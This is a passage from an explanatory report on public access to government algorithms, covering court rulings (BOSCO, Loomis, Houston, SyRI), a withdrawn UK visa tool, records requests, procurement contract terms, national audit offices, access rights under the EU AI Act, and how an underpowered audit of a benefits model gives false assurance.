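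Spain's Tribunal Supremo, in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), ordered the government to hand over a program's source code. The judges held that a description of the program wasn't enough to check exactly whether it followed the law. For example, a specification might state the income limit correctly while the code compared applicants' income with the limit for the wrong year.

The court rejected the government's copyright objection, although Civio conceded that copyright covered the program. Copyright lets creators recover their investment, but the court thought this mattered much less for a program the state had written to carry out its own public duties. The government could also protect itself by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or by forbidding other uses of it.

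The security objection was more serious. A ministry expert warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach records about applicants' disabilities or experience of gender-based violence. But Spain's national cryptology centre had said that disclosure makes vulnerabilities more severe in any application. The court replied that if such a general risk justified withholding code, nobody would ever have a right to see public-sector code. It added that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early enough to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

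The ruling may not help much with a fraud model. Civio can compare BOSCO's code with the law, but no law lists the characteristics of a likely fraudster, so an auditor of a trained model also needs its parameters, its outputs and the ground truth. Spanish law also has a disclosure exemption for inspection and control work. The court rejected it here because the lower court had not explained why it applied. An office with a fraud model could argue that disclosure would help people game the model, and a future court would have to weigh that risk.

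### Why the courts reached different results

| Case | What outsiders couldn't see | Who else couldn't see it | Who suffered from the lack of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | How COMPAS weighs its factors | The judge | The defendant | Courts may use the score, with warnings |
| Houston | Code, and the data behind other teachers' scores | The school district, in the case of the code | The school district | Claim could go to trial; the district settled |
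| SyRI | Indicators, model and validation | The judges | The state | Legislation unlawful |
| BOSCO | Source code | The electricity companies | The state | Government must release the code |

Much of the difference comes from who had the burden of proof. Loomis had to show that his sentencing was unfair, and he lacked the information to do it. The Dutch state had to justify its intrusion into private life, and the Spanish government had to justify an exception to a general right of access. The Houston school district had to give teachers a real opportunity to find mistakes before firing them.

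The courts also disagreed about what it means for a score to be only one factor. The Wisconsin judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the state's supreme court accepted that. Houston's school district made a similar argument, but the judge there didn't believe hearing officers could freely ignore a score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

The Houston judge took the better approach by looking at how officials use the score. A score that is formally one factor among several can still decide every close case. To measure how often that happens, somebody would have to compare decisions made with and without the score rather than rely on a judge's recollection.

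### A visa tool withdrawn before any ruling

A government can also avoid a judgment by withdrawing the system. The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality, with more scrutiny for the red ones. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool discriminated and reinforced its own results, because refusing people from one country would raise that country's risk rating and lead to more refusals.

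In August 2020, before a court had ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process. It didn't admit that the tool was unlawful or publish the list of nationalities it treated as higher risk. The campaigners got the result they wanted, but applicants who had already been refused had no judgment to rely on. Outsiders also couldn't compare the replacement with the original to see whether it had the same fault.

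### What information laws produce

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested US open-records laws for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states, asking about six predictive programs used in areas such as policing, bail and child welfare. Only one recipient, Allegheny County, supplied both the rules behind its predictions and a substantial account of how the developers arrived at those rules.

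Besides the obstacle of trade secrecy, agencies often had no useful records to release. Some had never written down what they wanted the program to do or tested how well it worked, and others hadn't insisted that their contractors give them this information. Information laws generally can't make an agency create a document or run a new test, only release the documents it already has.

More recent requests have done little better. Rotterdam was a rare exception among the places that Lighthouse Reports asked. In the BOSCO case, Civio filed its request on 17 September 2018 and won on 11 September 2025, almost seven years later. Spanish law treats the ministry's failure to answer the original request as a refusal.

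After a delay that long, an office that retrains its model every year would be using the eighth version. If the law allows it, a requester can reduce this problem by asking for every version used up to the date of the reply.

### Buying a model and keeping the right to test it

Information laws usually cover what a public body holds, so an office can weaken them by leaving the code with its vendor. Houston's school district refused repeated requests from the teachers' side, saying it didn't have SAS's trade secrets in its "custody, control, or possession". This was true only because the district had signed a contract that left them with SAS.

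The case for secrecy in court is also stronger when the government buys a model from a vendor. The Spanish judges gave little weight to copyright in BOSCO because the state had created it for its own use. They might have set stricter conditions on access to a program that a vendor sells to many offices.

An office can avoid most of these problems by addressing them before it signs a contract. The terms below are based on what went wrong in the four cases.

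| What went wrong | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|
| Houston had no code to release | The office holds a current copy of the code, parameters and documentation |
| Houston never checked its scores | The office and outside auditors may test the deployed model and publish the results |
| Correcting one score meant paying for a full rerun | The vendor corrects errors and recalculates scores at its own expense |
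| Nobody in court knew how COMPAS used gender | The vendor must explain the model to a court and to both sides' experts, under a confidentiality order if necessary |
| BOSCO gave applicants no reasons | The software records the inputs and the reasons for every decision |

The office should also make sure that it can test the model after every update, not just before the first payment.

Amsterdam's standard clauses take a similar approach. They separate information about how a supplier built and checked a system, which the city can share more freely, from technical details such as source code, which the supplier provides for audits and legal proceedings. This gives the supplier some protection while still letting the city explain its own decisions.

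A small office may have little bargaining power if only one company sells what it needs. Several offices could negotiate together, or a national government could make the terms compulsory. If a vendor still refuses the terms, the Houston ruling suggests that an office shouldn't use that vendor's product for decisions that people have a right to contest.

### National audit offices

National audit offices have legal powers to obtain government records, so they don't depend on the goodwill of the bodies they examine. They report to parliament. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine systems used for purposes such as policing and housing benefit. Only three met all of the court's basic requirements.

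The requirements covered governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. The auditors found, for example, that the police didn't check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crime is likely. An outsider could have spent years trying to get the same information through requests and lawsuits.

But an audit of this kind mostly checks whether an organisation has the right procedures. A benefits office could meet a requirement to check for bias and still flag honest people in group B at nearly twice the rate of those in group A. The audit office would have to calculate the false positive rates, or publish the figures others need to do so.

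Nine systems are also a small sample of those in use. In a follow-up survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had entered only about 5% of them in the public register of algorithms and hadn't assessed the risks of more than half. The two publications measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether control improved between 2022 and 2024.

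The Court of Audit can't order a ministry to switch off a model. It relies on parliament and public pressure to make the ministry act on its findings, so publishing them matters more than it would for a regulator that can issue fines.

### Access under the EU AI Act

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, see the documentation and the data used to train and test systems classed as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who receives benefits. The authorities can demand a system's source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

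Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to see the documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body that suspects discrimination in a benefits model could therefore get it tested, but only through another authority.

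Neither article gives claimants, journalists or researchers access. The authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may learn little about what they find.

A 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, the right to see documentation is much less useful, because providers don't yet have to write it. Older models may have even longer, since the original Act gave systems already intended for use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

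The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably excludes BOSCO, even though a mistake in BOSCO, like one in a predictive model, can deny someone a benefit. For such programs, ordinary information law and the courts remain important.

### Whether an official inspector is enough

There is a good case for leaving the testing to an official inspector, whose legal powers can give access to individual records and code that no government office could safely publish. Most members of the public couldn't analyse a model themselves, but they could rely on the inspector's work, as they rely on kitchen inspections when they eat in restaurants.

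Two of the court cases partly support this view. The Dutch judges suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into SyRI. The Spanish judges gave more weight to releasing BOSCO's code because no independent authority supervised such programs. In both countries, a strong inspector might have weakened the argument for public access.

This case seems convincing for code and personal records, but it fails for individual decisions because an inspector usually tests the system as a whole. Even if an inspector found that 99% of the scores in a district with 6,000 teachers were correct, 60 teachers would have wrong scores, and a teacher facing dismissal couldn't tell whether she was one of them. She would need her own data and a way to have her score recalculated.

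An inspector may lack the staff to examine the model, or may examine the wrong thing. The public can't notice either problem if the inspector's work is secret too. Even an honest claimant under investigation doesn't know how many others the model has wrongly flagged.

Publishing confusion matrices with added noise, as Zaccour and colleagues recommend, would let outsiders check the inspector's conclusions about fairness. The matrices would have to cover the groups that outsiders ask about, because the office and the inspector might both overlook a group.

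### When a weak audit gives false assurance

An audit that couldn't have found a serious problem can do more harm than no audit, because it lets a government office tell claimants, journalists and judges that its model passed. Without an audit, the office would have to admit that it doesn't know whether the model is fair.

The value of a pass depends on how often an unfair model would also have passed. Suppose that half of all benefits models are fair and the other half have the 6-point gap from the running example. An auditor who sends 100 queries for each group will miss that gap about 75% of the time, and will correctly pass about 95% of fair models. The chance that a model that passed is unfair is then

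$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 44\%$$

The pass reduces the chance that the model is unfair only from 50% to 44%. With 490 queries per group, the auditor would miss the gap 20% of the time, and a pass would reduce that chance to 17%. A headline reporting that the model had passed an independent audit would be the same in both cases.

An audit that a model passes may have weaknesses other than its size. The auditor may have tested an old version, or counted flags without knowing which were wrong. Validating a model in one place may also be weak evidence of how it performs in another. The Wisconsin court cited a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory, but acknowledged that nobody had yet completed such a study in Wisconsin.

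The EU's AI Act carries a similar risk. For most high-risk uses, including public benefits, the company or public body that provides a system assesses for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It then puts a CE mark on the system, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods. Officials who see the mark could easily assume that someone independent has tested the model.

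Auditors can reduce the danger by stating in the summary, not just in an appendix, which version they tested, what the office withheld and the smallest gap they could reliably have detected. With 100 queries per group and a flag rate of 10% in group A, that gap is about 15 points. A claimants' association that read this figure would know that the audit hadn't ruled out a 6-point gap.
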